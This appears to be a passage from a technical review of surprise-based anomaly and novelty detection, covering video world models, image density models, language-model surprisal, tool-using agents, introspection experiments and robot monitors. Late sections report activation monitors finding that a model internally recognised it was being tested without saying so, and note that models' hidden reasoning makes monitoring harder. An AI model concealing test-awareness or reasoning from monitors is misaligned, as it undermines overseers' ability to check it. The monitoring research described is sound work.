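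A classifier can detect a violation that barely changes a model's average prediction error, even when both are based on the same features. Suppose a model describes a clip with 1,000 numbers, and a violation adds 1 unit of error to 20 of them. The average error rises by only 0.02. If the average error already varies by 0.05 between ordinary clips, because some are busier than others, that rise is hard to detect. A classifier trained on labelled examples can learn to rely on those 20 numbers and ignore the rest.

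The information is also easier to read in some parts of the network than in others. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, trained classifiers on every layer of several V-JEPA 2 models, using the simpler IntPhys videos. Accuracy was near 50 per cent in the early layers, jumped to about 85 to 95 per cent a third of the way through, and fell again toward the output. The usual surprise score compares features from the output end of the encoder, where this information is weaker. They also estimated that the information takes up only about 20 independent directions in features with a thousand or more dimensions.

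A more powerful classifier can extract more from V-JEPA 2 on IntPhys 2 than the 58 per cent result suggests. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) used a classifier that can relate different moments in a video. It judged about 83 per cent of single clips correctly, compared with 50 per cent when they trained it on randomly shuffled labels. The 83 per cent comes from one training run. On a stricter measure, that run scored 78 per cent, and the average over three runs was 66 per cent. The true accuracy is therefore probably lower than 83 per cent, but still well above the simple classifier's.

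Even then, the classifier may rely on something other than the order of events. Punzo and colleagues shuffled the frames of the test videos, which should destroy most evidence about how objects move. On the stricter measure, the score fell by 24 percentage points for V-JEPA 2 but did not change for a later version, V-JEPA 2.1. They also caution that a successful classifier shows only that the information is available, not that the model uses it to make forecasts.

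This distinction explains how V-JEPA 2 could fail with the sphere and still contain information about physics. However, Hristov and colleagues ran their classifier on IntPhys 2, not on the sphere clips, so they cannot say whether the model's features contained the information that the platform was solid. The model may have had no such information at all. The best evidence for a gap between what the features contain and what the prediction error reflects comes from IntPhys 2, where the more powerful classifier did well on single videos while V-JEPA 2's surprise score was close to chance.

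In a related analysis of the sphere clips, the researchers also found little connection between the encoder's final features and how much the error differed between possible and impossible endings. The experimental conditions and simple visual statistics already explained about 77 per cent of the variation in that difference, and adding distances between the features improved the prediction almost not at all.

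A classifier used as an alarm needs labelled examples of violations, and it may miss kinds that the examples don't include. Prediction error is appealing for detecting unexpected changes largely because it doesn't require such examples.

### Error at the place of the violation

Averaging hides where the error occurred as well as which features caused it. Xu and Cai give two examples from their early BabyView model, whose local and whole-video results often disagreed:

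| Impossible − possible error | At the violation | Over the whole video |
|---|---|---|
| Right place, wrong overall | +0.0691 | −0.0169 |
| Wrong place, right overall | −0.0318 | +0.0007 |

The whole-video difference is a weighted average:

whole video = s × (difference at the violation) + (1 − s) × (difference elsewhere)

Here s is the share of the predicted patches that show the violation. If s were 5 per cent, the difference elsewhere would be about −0.021 in the top row. The error rose where the violation occurred, but the possible video had enough extra error in the rest of the image to reverse the overall result. In the bottom row, the difference elsewhere would be only about +0.0025. The difference at the violation is negative and 13 times as large, but the positive difference would outweigh it by covering 95 per cent of the patches, and the ordinary paired test counts the pair as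 a success.

Measuring the error locally makes a correct answer more convincing, but agreement between the local and whole-video results is not evidence of knowledge. The BabyView model's two measures agreed on about 89 per cent of pairs before training. Agreement fell to about 59 per cent during training and returned to about 89 per cent by the end, when accuracy on these videos was still close to chance. For pairs where both measures gave the correct answer, the difference in error at the violation grew with training, so the model may have become more sensitive to some violations without detecting many more of them.

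Local measurement does not fix every failure. On videos that tested whether objects keep moving in the same direction, all four models Xu and Cai compared scored below 50 per cent by both measures. An alarm also could not use their method directly, because they located each violation by comparing the impossible video with its possible match.

### The parallel with the rotating screen

The rotating-screen dispute had the same structure as the sphere experiment, because the impossible event also contained the longer swing and infants could have been responding to either. In Baillargeon's 1987 study, the preference for the longer swing disappeared without the box, whereas V-JEPA 2's higher error for stopping was almost the same with either platform. Researchers can establish what a model's error responds to much more precisely than they can for an infant's looking. They can read the model's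 error for every patch and frame, and can rerun a clip as often as needed without earlier clips affecting the result, provided the model does not learn during the test. An infant gives one looking time per trial and may be bored, tired or more familiar with the display by the next trial, which is why Bogartz and colleagues needed terms for familiarity and novelty in their model of looking time.

### Other models, scores and training

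A defender of surprise scores could reply that the sphere experiment tested one model and one scoring method, on scenes unlike the model's training videos. Researchers have tested parts of this reply, but not on the sphere clips.

The high scores on IntPhys give some reason to think another general video model might do better. Training on different video has not helped so far. The model that Su and colleagues trained on children's head-camera recordings scored at chance on IntPhys 2, though that test was too hard for the other models too.

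The score could instead use another layer of the network. Joseph and colleagues trained a new predictor on each layer of a V-JEPA 2 model and repeated the paired IntPhys test. Features from the middle third of the network gave the best surprise scores. This is promising because it improves the prediction error itself instead of replacing it with a classifier. But IntPhys is the test these models already do well on, and the middle layers may be no better at representing whether a platform will stop a ball.

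The choice of time window also matters. Hristov and colleagues averaged the error over a single three-second forecast, whereas Garrido and colleagues moved a short window through each video and could use the highest score from any window. A moving window might not solve the problem with the sphere. Once the sphere has stopped, the next window starts with it stationary, and the model will probably forecast that it stays there, whether it is on a platform or in midair. The result would depend on the few windows around the moment of contact, when the forecast would still have to account for the platform.

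Training on the scenes in question is the most plausible remedy, because V-JEPA 2's training data may have included too few balls and split platforms. Maes and colleagues trained LeWorldModel this way, and its error rose more for jumps than for colour changes. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Actions from One State*, tried to strengthen this kind of sensitivity. Ordinary training data record the outcome of only one action at each moment, so the team returned the simulator to the same state, ran two different actions, and trained a model called Fork-JEPA to predict the difference between the outcomes.

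They then tested both models on 100 sets of matched events per task. Each set compared normal events with a jump and a colour change. The table gives ratios of average errors, calculated from their results.

| Task | Model | Jump ÷ colour change | Colour change ÷ normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving between rooms | LeWorldModel | 1.3 | 23 |
| | Fork-JEPA | 7.5 | 59 |
| Pushing a block | LeWorldModel | 2.5 | 80 |
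| | Fork-JEPA | 3.4 | 68 |
| Handling a cube | LeWorldModel | 1.9 | 139 |
| | Fork-JEPA | 3.0 | 100 |

Fork-JEPA separated jumps from colour changes better in every task, most clearly in the task of moving between rooms. Training on the right experience can therefore make the error more specific to impossible movement. But a colour change still raised Fork-JEPA's error to between 59 and 100 times its normal level, so a threshold set just above normal would flag colour changes as well as jumps. A higher threshold might separate the two, but that depends on how much the scores vary between events, which the averages do not show.

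The figures for LeWorldModel also differ from those in the original report, where colour changes caused only a small, non-significant rise. Wu and colleagues measured the error at the exact step when the colour changed, and in the block-pushing task they recoloured the goal instead of the block. These choices may explain part of the difference.

A jump is also an easier test than the sphere experiment because a jump is impossible wherever it happens, so a model could detect it by having a high error for any large, sudden movement, whatever the surroundings. To test the reply properly, researchers would have to train a model on balls landing on solid platforms and falling through gaps, then repeat the crossed design with a fixed threshold. If the trained model passed, V-JEPA 2 probably failed because it lacked knowledge, not because it used prediction error. The trained model would still need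 testing on unfamiliar scenes, since an alarm for unexpected changes has to work outside its training conditions.

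## Low probability as a sign of novelty in images and text

Unlike prediction error, surprisal accounts for how uncertain a forecast was. Many models of images and text can assign a probability to any input, but using low probability as an alarm for novelty is unreliable, because ordinary events are often very improbable and a very strange event can be the most probable one.

### A thousand tosses of a biased coin

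Suppose a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, and someone tosses it 1,000 times. Each head carries 0.152 bits of surprisal and each tail 3.32 bits, so

all heads: 1,000 × 0.152 = 152 bits

900 heads and 100 tails: 900 × 0.152 + 100 × 3.32 = 469 bits

Suppose a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time is flipped 1,000 times. The most likely single sequence is all heads, because changing any head to a tail makes the sequence one-ninth as likely. Yet the probability of all heads is less than one in 10⁴⁵, so anyone who saw it would suspect the coin. Any particular sequence with 100 tails is far less probable, but there are about 10¹⁴⁰ of them, and together they come up about 4 per cent of the time.

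About 96 per cent of runs have between 81 and 119 tails, so their surprisal is between roughly 409 and 529 bits. An alarm set to ring above 529 bits would ring for about 2 per cent of ordinary runs but not for a run of all heads, which is the strangest outcome.

The usual remedy is to check for typicality. An outcome is typical if its surprisal is close to the model's entropy, which is the average surprisal of the model's own outcomes. A typicality test flags outcomes whose surprisal is either too low or too high. The standard deviation of surprisal here is about 30 bits, so the test flags all heads, which is 317 bits below average, or more than ten standard deviations.

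Typicality still misses some strange outcomes. A run of 900 heads followed by 100 tails carries exactly 469 bits, although no one would believe it came from ordinary tossing. The model treats the tosses as independent, so surprisal depends only on the number of tails, not their order.

### Unfamiliar images with high likelihood

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues made the problem widely known in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). They trained a model, Glow, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of things such as dogs, horses and trucks, and then gave it photographs of house numbers from another set, SVHN. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and the table shows the average surprisal per number.

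| Images given to the CIFAR-10 model | Bits per number |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, used in training | 3.39 |
| CIFAR-10, new | 3.46 |
| House numbers | 2.39 |

A typical house number was therefore about 3,300 bits less surprising than a new photograph of the kind the model was trained on. The whole distribution had shifted, so a few odd images can't explain the result. Two other kinds of model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, gave the same result. So did other pairs of image sets, such as handwritten digits given to a model trained on clothing. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood than house numbers.

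Glow turns an image x into a list of numbers z through reversible steps, and its likelihood has two parts:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log (local change in volume)

The first part was slightly lower for house numbers, as it should be, but the second part, the volume term, was much higher and outweighed it. Even when Nalisnick and colleagues rebuilt the model so that the volume term was the same for every image, house numbers still got the higher likelihood. For this simpler version, they could trace the difference to the averages and variances of the two image sets and the shape of the model's density. This suggests that a set of less varied images can get a higher likelihood whatever the images show.

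*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), by most of the same team, proposed typicality as the explanation. An all-black image had the highest density of any image they tried on the clothing model, but the model never generated one. Similarly, a thousand heads is the most likely single sequence from a coin weighted toward heads, but it almost never occurs. Density is probability per unit of volume, so a region with high density can still have a tiny total probability if its volume is small.

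Their test compares the average surprisal of a batch of M images with the model's entropy, which they estimate from the training images:

distance from typical = | average surprisal of the batch − entropy |

They set the threshold by computing this distance for many batches of held-out ordinary images. The test detected the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases, but its results for the same pair of image sets could vary drastically between models. It also fails if the typical outcomes of the new source lie inside the typical set of the old one, as the run of 900 heads and 100 tails does.

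Batches help because averaging reduces the effect of ordinary variation between images. A monitor that must react to a single image has no others to average it with. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) concluded that nobody had yet applied typicality successfully to single images from general distributions, partly because the typical set is hard to define outside simple cases such as independent coin tosses.

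### Density depends on the choice of coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a perfect model would not eliminate these failures, because density depends on how we choose to describe the data.

If z = f(x) is a reversible change of description, the densities are related by

density of z = density of x ÷ |rate at which z changes with x|

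Suppose a factory makes square tiles with sides between 1 and 3 units, all equally likely. The probability density of the side length is 0.5 for every tile, so no tile looks unusual. If the factory records area instead, the density becomes 1 ÷ (4 × side), which is 0.25 for the smallest tile and 0.083 for the largest. An alarm that flags densities below 0.1 would now flag every tile with a side above 2.5. If the factory records 1 ÷ side, the density is side² ÷ 2, and the smallest tiles have the lowest density. All three measurements describe the same tiles and contain the same information.

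Le Lan and Dinh show that this holds much more generally. Under weak conditions, any distribution can be reversibly transformed so that every point has the same density. A typicality test then fails too, because every point has the average surprisal. They also show how to build a transformation that gives each point any chosen density, including densities that reverse the original ranking, by altering only one dimension of the data.

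One argument against density-based methods is that whether something is an anomaly should depend on the thing itself. If two descriptions carry the same information, a method with unlimited data should flag the same things under both, and density-based methods do not. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives a numerical example with two overlapping bell curves, one for ordinary events and one for the signal of interest. After a suitable change of coordinates, the signal falls where ordinary events are densest, so a search for low density misses it.

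Even if nobody uses such contrived transformations and pixels are a sensible way to describe a picture, density methods still depend on someone having chosen a good description, which is prior knowledge about what counts as unusual. Le Lan and Dinh draw the same conclusion and recommend stating that knowledge explicitly. Their argument concerns continuous data and does not apply directly to coin tosses or text, where relabelling the outcomes leaves every probability unchanged. The problem of the thousand heads still applies to those cases.

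### Likelihood ratios and distances between features

One repair compares two models. The first, p, learns from ordinary images and the second, q, from altered copies of them, so that q captures general features such as background and smoothness. The score is

likelihood ratio = log p(x) − log q(x)

Anything that raises an image's likelihood under both models cancels out in the ratio. The ratio also avoids Le Lan and Dinh's objection, because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same number. The choice of q still matters a great deal.

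*Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) tested the ratio with several ways of altering the images and changed the brightness of the house numbers. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs, where 0.5 is chance.

| Alteration used for the second model | Brightness × 0.2 | Normal | Brightness × 1.8 |
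|---|---|---|---|
| Compression by SVD | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Compression by DCT | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.995 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Random changes | 0.004 | 0.05 | 0.46 |

At normal brightness, three of the four versions work well. But the blurred version goes from almost perfect on dark images to worse than chance on bright ones, and SVD compression has the opposite weakness. Tests at normal brightness alone would not have revealed these problems. Someone building a monitor also cannot pick whichever alteration will work best, because they do not know in advance what the unfamiliar images will look like.

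Another fix uses distance instead of probability. A network turns each image into features, and the monitor measures how far a new image's features are from those of familiar images. Random network distillation is a related method. One network learns to imitate the output of a fixed random network on ordinary images, and the score is the distance between the two outputs. In the same brightness tests, this method averaged between 0.92 and 0.97 with compression or blur, much steadier than the likelihood ratio, but only 0.20 with random changes.

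Distances between features depend on the encoder, much as densities depend on coordinates. For example, LeWorldModel has a higher error for blue blocks than for orange ones. These distances may not match the operator's judgment of what is similar.

### Surprisal in text

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) based on the text so far, so surprisal is easy to compute for every token without extra training. Surprisal rises sharply at a garbled string, a word in the wrong language or a sudden change of subject.

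Surprisal is a much weaker guide to whether a statement is true than to whether it is novel. Suppose a model reads "The meeting is on" and gives each of the five weekdays a probability of 18 per cent. Each day then has a surprisal of about 2.5 bits, so changing Tuesday to Thursday makes no difference. The surprisal would rise only if something led the model to give Tuesday a higher probability, such as an earlier mention of the day in the same document. A popular misconception could even have a lower surprisal than the correct answer if it appeared more often in the training data.

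Harmless text can also have high surprisal. A random ten-digit order number has a surprisal of about 33 bits, or 3.3 per digit, however many order numbers the model has seen. Conversely, surprisal can be low when something is wrong. If a broken program prints the same line repeatedly, a good language model soon predicts each repetition almost perfectly, so surprisal falls just when an operator should be worried.

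As with video, averaging improbability over a long document can hide a single altered word. Looking for the least probable words instead would also pick out order numbers and unusual surnames.

### Agents that miss a wrong value

A language-model agent, which uses tools to carry out tasks, might do better than its token surprisal because it can compare a result with its instructions and with earlier results. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested this with six models on 24 simulated tasks, such as booking travel and managing files. In each faulty trial, a tool failed at one step. It timed out, disappeared, rejected a parameter as though its name had changed, or returned a wrong value that looked normal. The wrong value might be a number changed by 20 to 60 per cent or a list with an item missing.

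A separate language model, which did not know whether there had been a fault, judged from the agent's next words whether it had treated the result as a problem:

| What the tool returned | Agent reported a problem |
|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A correct value | 26.8% |

The three kinds of explicit error produced rates within a point of one another, although they required quite different responses, which suggests that agents were mostly reacting to the error message. Agents did notice some wrong values, reporting 58.8 per cent of them compared with 26.8 per cent of correct values, but the balanced accuracy of their reports was only 66 per cent. If one result in 100 were wrong in this way, about 2 per cent of the reports would concern a wrong value.

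These figures depend on what agents wrote, so an agent that detected a problem without mentioning it would count as having missed it. The judging also matched a human coder's on only about 86 per cent of the trials that both coded. The models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, are older than the best available in late 2026, so the exact rates may be out of date.

Kraishan tried telling agents to check briefly, after each call, whether the result was what they expected. In the two models tested, detection of wrong values went from 60.6 to 59.6 per cent. An earlier study by Sun and colleagues found that a short warning helped, but the model in that study judged a single result on request, which may be easier than noticing an error while carrying out a longer plan.

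More reasoning did not help either. After a fault, reasoning models reported problems 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families, changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and recovered about equally often. A change of action is therefore poor evidence that an agent has noticed what went wrong.

An ordinary program can detect some changes better. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) changed tool interfaces, for instance by renaming fields, and examined the calls that its main model then got wrong. A simple check of the call's format could detect the fault in 20 of 22 cases on one test and all 45 on another. Such a check can't detect a wrong number in the correct format, so it does not help with the faults that agents miss most.

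### Recognising a change and acting on it

An agent has more chances to notice a lasting change in its environment than a single wrong result, but the change may require a different plan. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built pairs of computer tasks to study such changes. They took a successful solution, found something it relied on, such as permission to write to a folder, and changed that without telling the agent. The goal stayed the same and was still achievable.

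Across seven models, average success fell from 84.1 to 53.4 per cent on one set of tasks, and from 63.6 to 37.6 per cent and 56.2 to 39.8 per cent on two others. Some of this drop results from the study's design, because the researchers kept only changes that made the original solution fail. The figures therefore do not measure how often ordinary software updates would make an agent fail.

The comparison with a third version of each task is more informative. In that version, the instructions for the first set described what had changed but not what to do about it, and agents recovered 71.7 per cent of the lost success on average. Most of the difficulty was therefore in working out what had changed while doing the task, although some remained even when agents knew.

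An agent can recognise that something is wrong without adapting to it. According to a language model that labelled each step, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised the change in about 80 per cent of attempts, but GPT-5.5 went on to revise its strategy in 77.5 per cent and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1 per cent. The weaker agents more often repeated an approach that had already failed.

Training can improve this. A small model, Qwen3-8B, solved 11.1 per cent of the changed tasks after training on ordinary tasks alone. When half its training tasks contained such changes, it solved 27.6 per cent, with almost no loss on the ordinary ones. The test tasks were new, but the same automated process made the changes in both training and test tasks, so it's unclear how well the skill would carry over to other kinds of changes.

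Newer models have related problems. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) asked agents to work out which factors affect an environment and how. Agents gave identical assessments before and after a change in 36.3 per cent of the relevant episodes, and GPT-6-Luna did so in 65.6 per cent. Agents often settled early on a mostly correct but incomplete account, so they could miss a change in a factor they had overlooked.

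*Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tested agents that knew the unusual rule from the start. They could travel back in time once to change a fact, but anything they had already read would stay true. Reading the wrong record could therefore make the task impossible. Several models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5, read such a record in a quarter to three quarters of episodes. Adding a one-sentence reminder to the rule removed a third to a half of these mistakes, and repeating it on every record removed most of them. The models could work out what the rule implied, but did not reliably do so when it mattered.

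An agent may notice something without acting on it. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted ready-made solutions where agents would find them. In over 90 per cent of attempts in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps, agents saw documentation for a command that returned the complete solution, but they used the command in under 7 per cent. The researchers conclude that agents lack curiosity about unexpected information, but an agent might also ignore such a command because using it looks like cheating. The wrong tool results and the broken strategies are better evidence that agents fail to notice the unexpected, because in those cases the agent had no good reason to carry on as before.

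### Asking a model whether something is amiss

Agents in these studies could mention a problem at any time. A more direct method is to ask them. But language models learn from large amounts of human writing about thoughts and feelings, so they can produce a convincing report whether or not it reflects anything inside them.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, work that Anthropic first released in 2025, addressed this by planting something known inside the model and checking the report against it. For a word such as "dust", the method is:

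1. Record the model's internal activity in response to a request to talk about dust.
2. Subtract the average activity for similar requests about other words. The remainder represents the concept.
3. Tell the model that researchers may have planted a thought, and ask whether it detects one.
4. Add the concept to the model's activity while it answers.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported detecting a thought before mentioning the planted word, and then named the thought correctly. Otherwise the model could have inferred the thought from its own earlier text about dust. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength, and gave no false reports in 100 trials with nothing planted. The planted concepts did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" does not explain the result.

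Lindsey chose the layer and strength that worked best, so 20 per cent is an upper estimate for these conditions. There were no false reports in 100 trials, but that is compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent. At a 3 per cent rate, if one conversation in 1,000 contained a disturbance, more than 99 per cent of the reports would be false.

The results also depend on what the model is asked. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes in 42 per cent of trials with a planted concept and 20 per cent without one, a balanced accuracy of 61 per cent. Only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the concept. In deployment, the kind of disturbance would not usually be known in advance, so this general question may be closer to what would be asked in practice.

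Lindsey also inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's own reply and then asked the model about it. Opus 4.1 tended to call the word an accident. But if Lindsey added the concept of bread to the model's internal activity before the inserted word, the model tended to accept the word as intended. The conversation was the same in both cases, so the answer must have depended partly on the earlier internal activity. This closely resembles a violation-of-expectation study, because the model seems to compare what it had been about to say with what appeared.

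### Replications and a simpler explanation

Later work extended the method to models that anyone can download. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that these models can detect concepts planted earlier in a conversation, based mainly on experiments with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection and no false positives across varied prompts. Detection was strongest when the model answered as a trained assistant, so the ability seems to come largely from the later stages of training. Lindsey likewise found that models without that training had detection rates no higher than their false alarm rates.

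*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues, based on tens of thousands of trials on Qwen and Llama models, that models detect that something is there without having access to what it is. Lindsey's results partly support this. When the researchers added random numbers, Opus 4.1 sometimes reported a planted thought, and the words it named had no clear pattern. However, it named real concepts correctly far too often for guessing to explain. An operator might therefore trust a model's report that something is wrong more than its account of what is wrong.

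Macar and colleagues also discuss "probability matching", an explanation that Lederman and Mahowald (2026) examined. A planted concept changes which words the model expects. The model may then assign low probability to the ordinary text in front of it and report an anomaly for that reason. If this is right, the model's verbal report is partly based on its own surprisal and would share some of surprisal's weaknesses. The report would still describe a real internal mismatch, but less directly than it appears to.

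Light additional training makes models much better at reporting planted concepts. Macar and colleagues cite work by Rivera and Africa (2026) in which trained models detected these concepts with up to 95.5 per cent accuracy and named 71.2 per cent of them, with no false positives. The concepts tested were not in the training set. A model's failure to report a disturbance is therefore weak evidence that it contains no trace of one. But this training targets one kind of disturbance, and the model may not report others.

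All these experiments disturb the model's internal activity directly, which rarely happens in ordinary use. They show that a model's reports can depend on its internal states, but they do not test whether it would report that a file or rule had changed. Kraishan's agents are better evidence on that question, and they missed about two in five wrong values.

### Spoken reports and measured signals

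Unlike a surprisal score, a spoken report can identify what is wrong. An operator can check a report such as "The tank holds 50 litres, but the reading is 70." A score of 12 bits might result from a false reading, a rare surname or a change of subject.

Whether a model reports detecting something depends not only on whether it did, but also on how someone asks, how training has shaped its willingness to answer, and whether it answers honestly. In Lindsey's experiments, versions of the models with less training to refuse sometimes had many more false positives. A measured signal does not depend on the model's willingness to answer, and an operator can adjust its threshold to get fewer false alarms or fewer misses. With a yes-or-no report, the operator can do this only if the model also gives a degree of confidence.

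A model's surprisal and its reports that something is odd cannot replace each other, and agreement between them is informative only if they come from different sources. If probability matching explains the reports, a report that something is odd adds no evidence beyond the high surprisal. Independent checks of the file or tool are more useful.

Some monitors read a model's internal activity rather than its output. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. A good description must therefore contain enough information to reconstruct the activity. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model's activity indicated that it was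 being tested, although its output did not mention this. Other methods supported these findings.

This shows that a monitor can find something missing from the model's output. But a language model also writes the descriptions, and its training rewards successful reconstruction rather than truth. A fluent description could contain wrong details, as a spoken report could, so the independent checks matter.

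Demand for such monitors is growing because models' written reasoning may become less informative. Anthropic's interpretability team notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

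Trust in the alternatives is still limited. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood. Lindsey writes that as readable reasoning declines, it becomes more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect internal activity, so Anthropic's team evidently does not consider them finished.

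## Surprise as a running monitor

Experimental robots and simulated vehicles already compute surprise scores as they run, when nobody can supply a matched event for comparison. If the score is high, a simulated car may ignore a camera, a monitor may alert a crane operator, or a robot may save a few frames of video. The number of errors users can tolerate depends mostly on the response.

### Faulty sensors

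When glare blinds a camera, its images differ from what a world model predicted, so surprise should reveal the fault. Zollicoffer and colleagues tested this idea in the CARLA driving simulator and in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. Their agents had several sensors, or several views of the same scene. At each step, the agent searched for the combination of sensors with the lowest Bayesian surprise and used only that combination to choose its action. The researchers switched sensors off at random during training so that a missing sensor would not itself cause surprise.

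They then corrupted up to five of the simulated car's sensors with noise, glare, jitter or delay, always leaving at least one intact. The agent that chose which sensors to use generally earned more reward than the others. Delay still hurt every agent's performance, perhaps because an out-of-date image looks normal on its own.

For agents with a single sensor, Zollicoffer and colleagues set the threshold five standard deviations above the average reconstruction error in normal conditions. If the errors followed a bell curve, about one ordinary image in 3.5 million would exceed it, or one false alarm every two days at 20 images a second. But prediction errors are often more extreme than a bell curve would predict. Without that assumption, the only guarantee is that at most one image in 26 exceeds the threshold, so the true rate has to be measured. The main driving results include the agent's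 reward but not how often it rejected good images.

A surprising sensor reading may be correct. If a child runs into the road and only the front camera shows it, an agent that prefers unsurprising sensors may ignore that camera. The experiments corrupted only the sensors, so they do not test this case.

### Changed dynamics

In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023), Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues treated high surprise as a sign that the world had changed. They looked for lasting changes, such as lava appearing in a grid world or the cars in a video game becoming invisible. Choosing a threshold for such changes requires guessing their size, so the researchers compared quantities inside the world model instead.

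Let h be the agent's history, x the current image, and h₀ an empty history. Each D below is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's estimate of the current state from both h and x and its estimate from the information in brackets. The agent raises an alarm when

D(h) > D(h₀) − D(h₀, x)

The left side is the usual Bayesian surprise, which is small when the model can forecast the state well from the history. The right side measures how much the image helps when the model has no history. In a familiar world, the left side might be 0.5 and the right side 6 − 1 = 5. A strange image raises the left side, perhaps to 4, and tends to lower the right, perhaps to 5 − 3 = 2. The left side then exceeds the right, which triggers the alarm.

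The method did better than existing detectors in games and simulated control tasks. It needs no threshold tuning, but it can still raise false alarms. Early in training, for example, the model forecasts so poorly that it flags everything.

An agent cannot tell from high surprise alone whether its camera is broken or the world has changed. It should ignore the camera's output in the first case but pay close attention to it in the second. Comparing sensors can help, because a real change will often affect several of them in compatible ways.

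Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, built a monitor for a robotic crane that can work from external cameras alone. They trained it in simulation with many different motor strengths and payload weights. From about three seconds of movement, the model estimates how the crane is currently behaving and forecasts what it will do next. It then divides each error by the uncertainty it had predicted:

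scaled error = |observed − predicted| ÷ predicted standard deviation

If the payload is 3 cm from its forecast position, the scaled error is 1.5 when the predicted standard deviation is 2 cm and 6 when it is 0.5 cm. Scaling partly solves the problem with the ball that may come out on either side of a screen. The predicted standard deviation would be the distance from the middle to either exit, so a ball that came out on either side would score only 1. But a ball that appeared in the middle would still score 0, because a single bell curve cannot represent two exits.

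The monitor averages the scaled errors over one second and compares the result with a reference set of ten normal runs. It computes another score by comparing the crane's estimated properties, such as motor strength, with those from the same ten runs. Each score has its own threshold.

Beddow and colleagues tested the monitor on 240 runs of a real crane. In 40 runs something struck the payload or cable, in 120 a motor was weakened or stopped, and 80 were normal. They measured average precision, the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over different hit rates. The monitor reached 0.93 with motion-capture equipment and 0.77 with cameras alone, compared with 0.17 for a random signal. A similar model that used only prediction error reached 0.84 with motion capture but only 0.41 with cameras alone, so the second score helps most when measurements are noisy. With cameras alone, the system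 identified the weakened motor 88 per cent of the time.

These are strong results on real equipment, but two-thirds of the runs contained a fault. Faults would be much rarer on a working crane, so a larger share of alarms would be false even if the monitor performed equally well. The researchers also left out runs where the cameras were blocked or lost sight of the payload.

### Robot policies that fail

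A robot policy is the program that chooses a robot's actions. It can fail although every motor and camera works, for example by gripping an object badly. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) reports tests of a world-model monitor on a simulated robot picking up a needle:

| | Wrist camera | Fixed camera |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped needle, detected | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
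| Insecure grasp, detected | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| No failure, false alarms | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Depending on the camera's position, the monitor detected almost every insecure grasp or none. It raised no false alarms, which is encouraging, but 20 normal runs are too few to show that the false alarm rate is low. A monitor that raised a false alarm in 14 per cent of normal runs would still have about a 5 per cent chance of raising none in 20 runs.

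Several groups use conformal prediction to calibrate their thresholds on normal runs. Suppose an operator records 99 normal runs, notes the highest surprise score in each, and sets the threshold at the 95th lowest of these values. The chance that the next normal run exceeds the threshold is at most 5 per cent, however the scores are distributed. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) applies the method to two-armed robots that handle cables in a data centre. The researchers trained a world model only on normal runs and calibrated thresholds for its forecast error and its uncertainty. Each score detected failures better than five existing methods.

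The guarantee holds only if future normal runs resemble the calibration runs, a limitation that *Foresight* (2026) acknowledges for its own robot monitor. A change in lighting or a new type of cable could break the guarantee even if the robot doesn't fail. The number of calibration runs also limits how low a false alarm rate the method can guarantee. With 20 runs, the lowest is one in 21.

### A vehicle's own movement

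When a camera turns, the whole image changes even if nothing in the scene does. *DINO-Explorer* (Jin, Lessa and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in an underwater vehicle that looks for events of scientific interest. An image network called DINOv3 turns each frame into a list of features, and a small predictor forecasts the next list from the previous 50.

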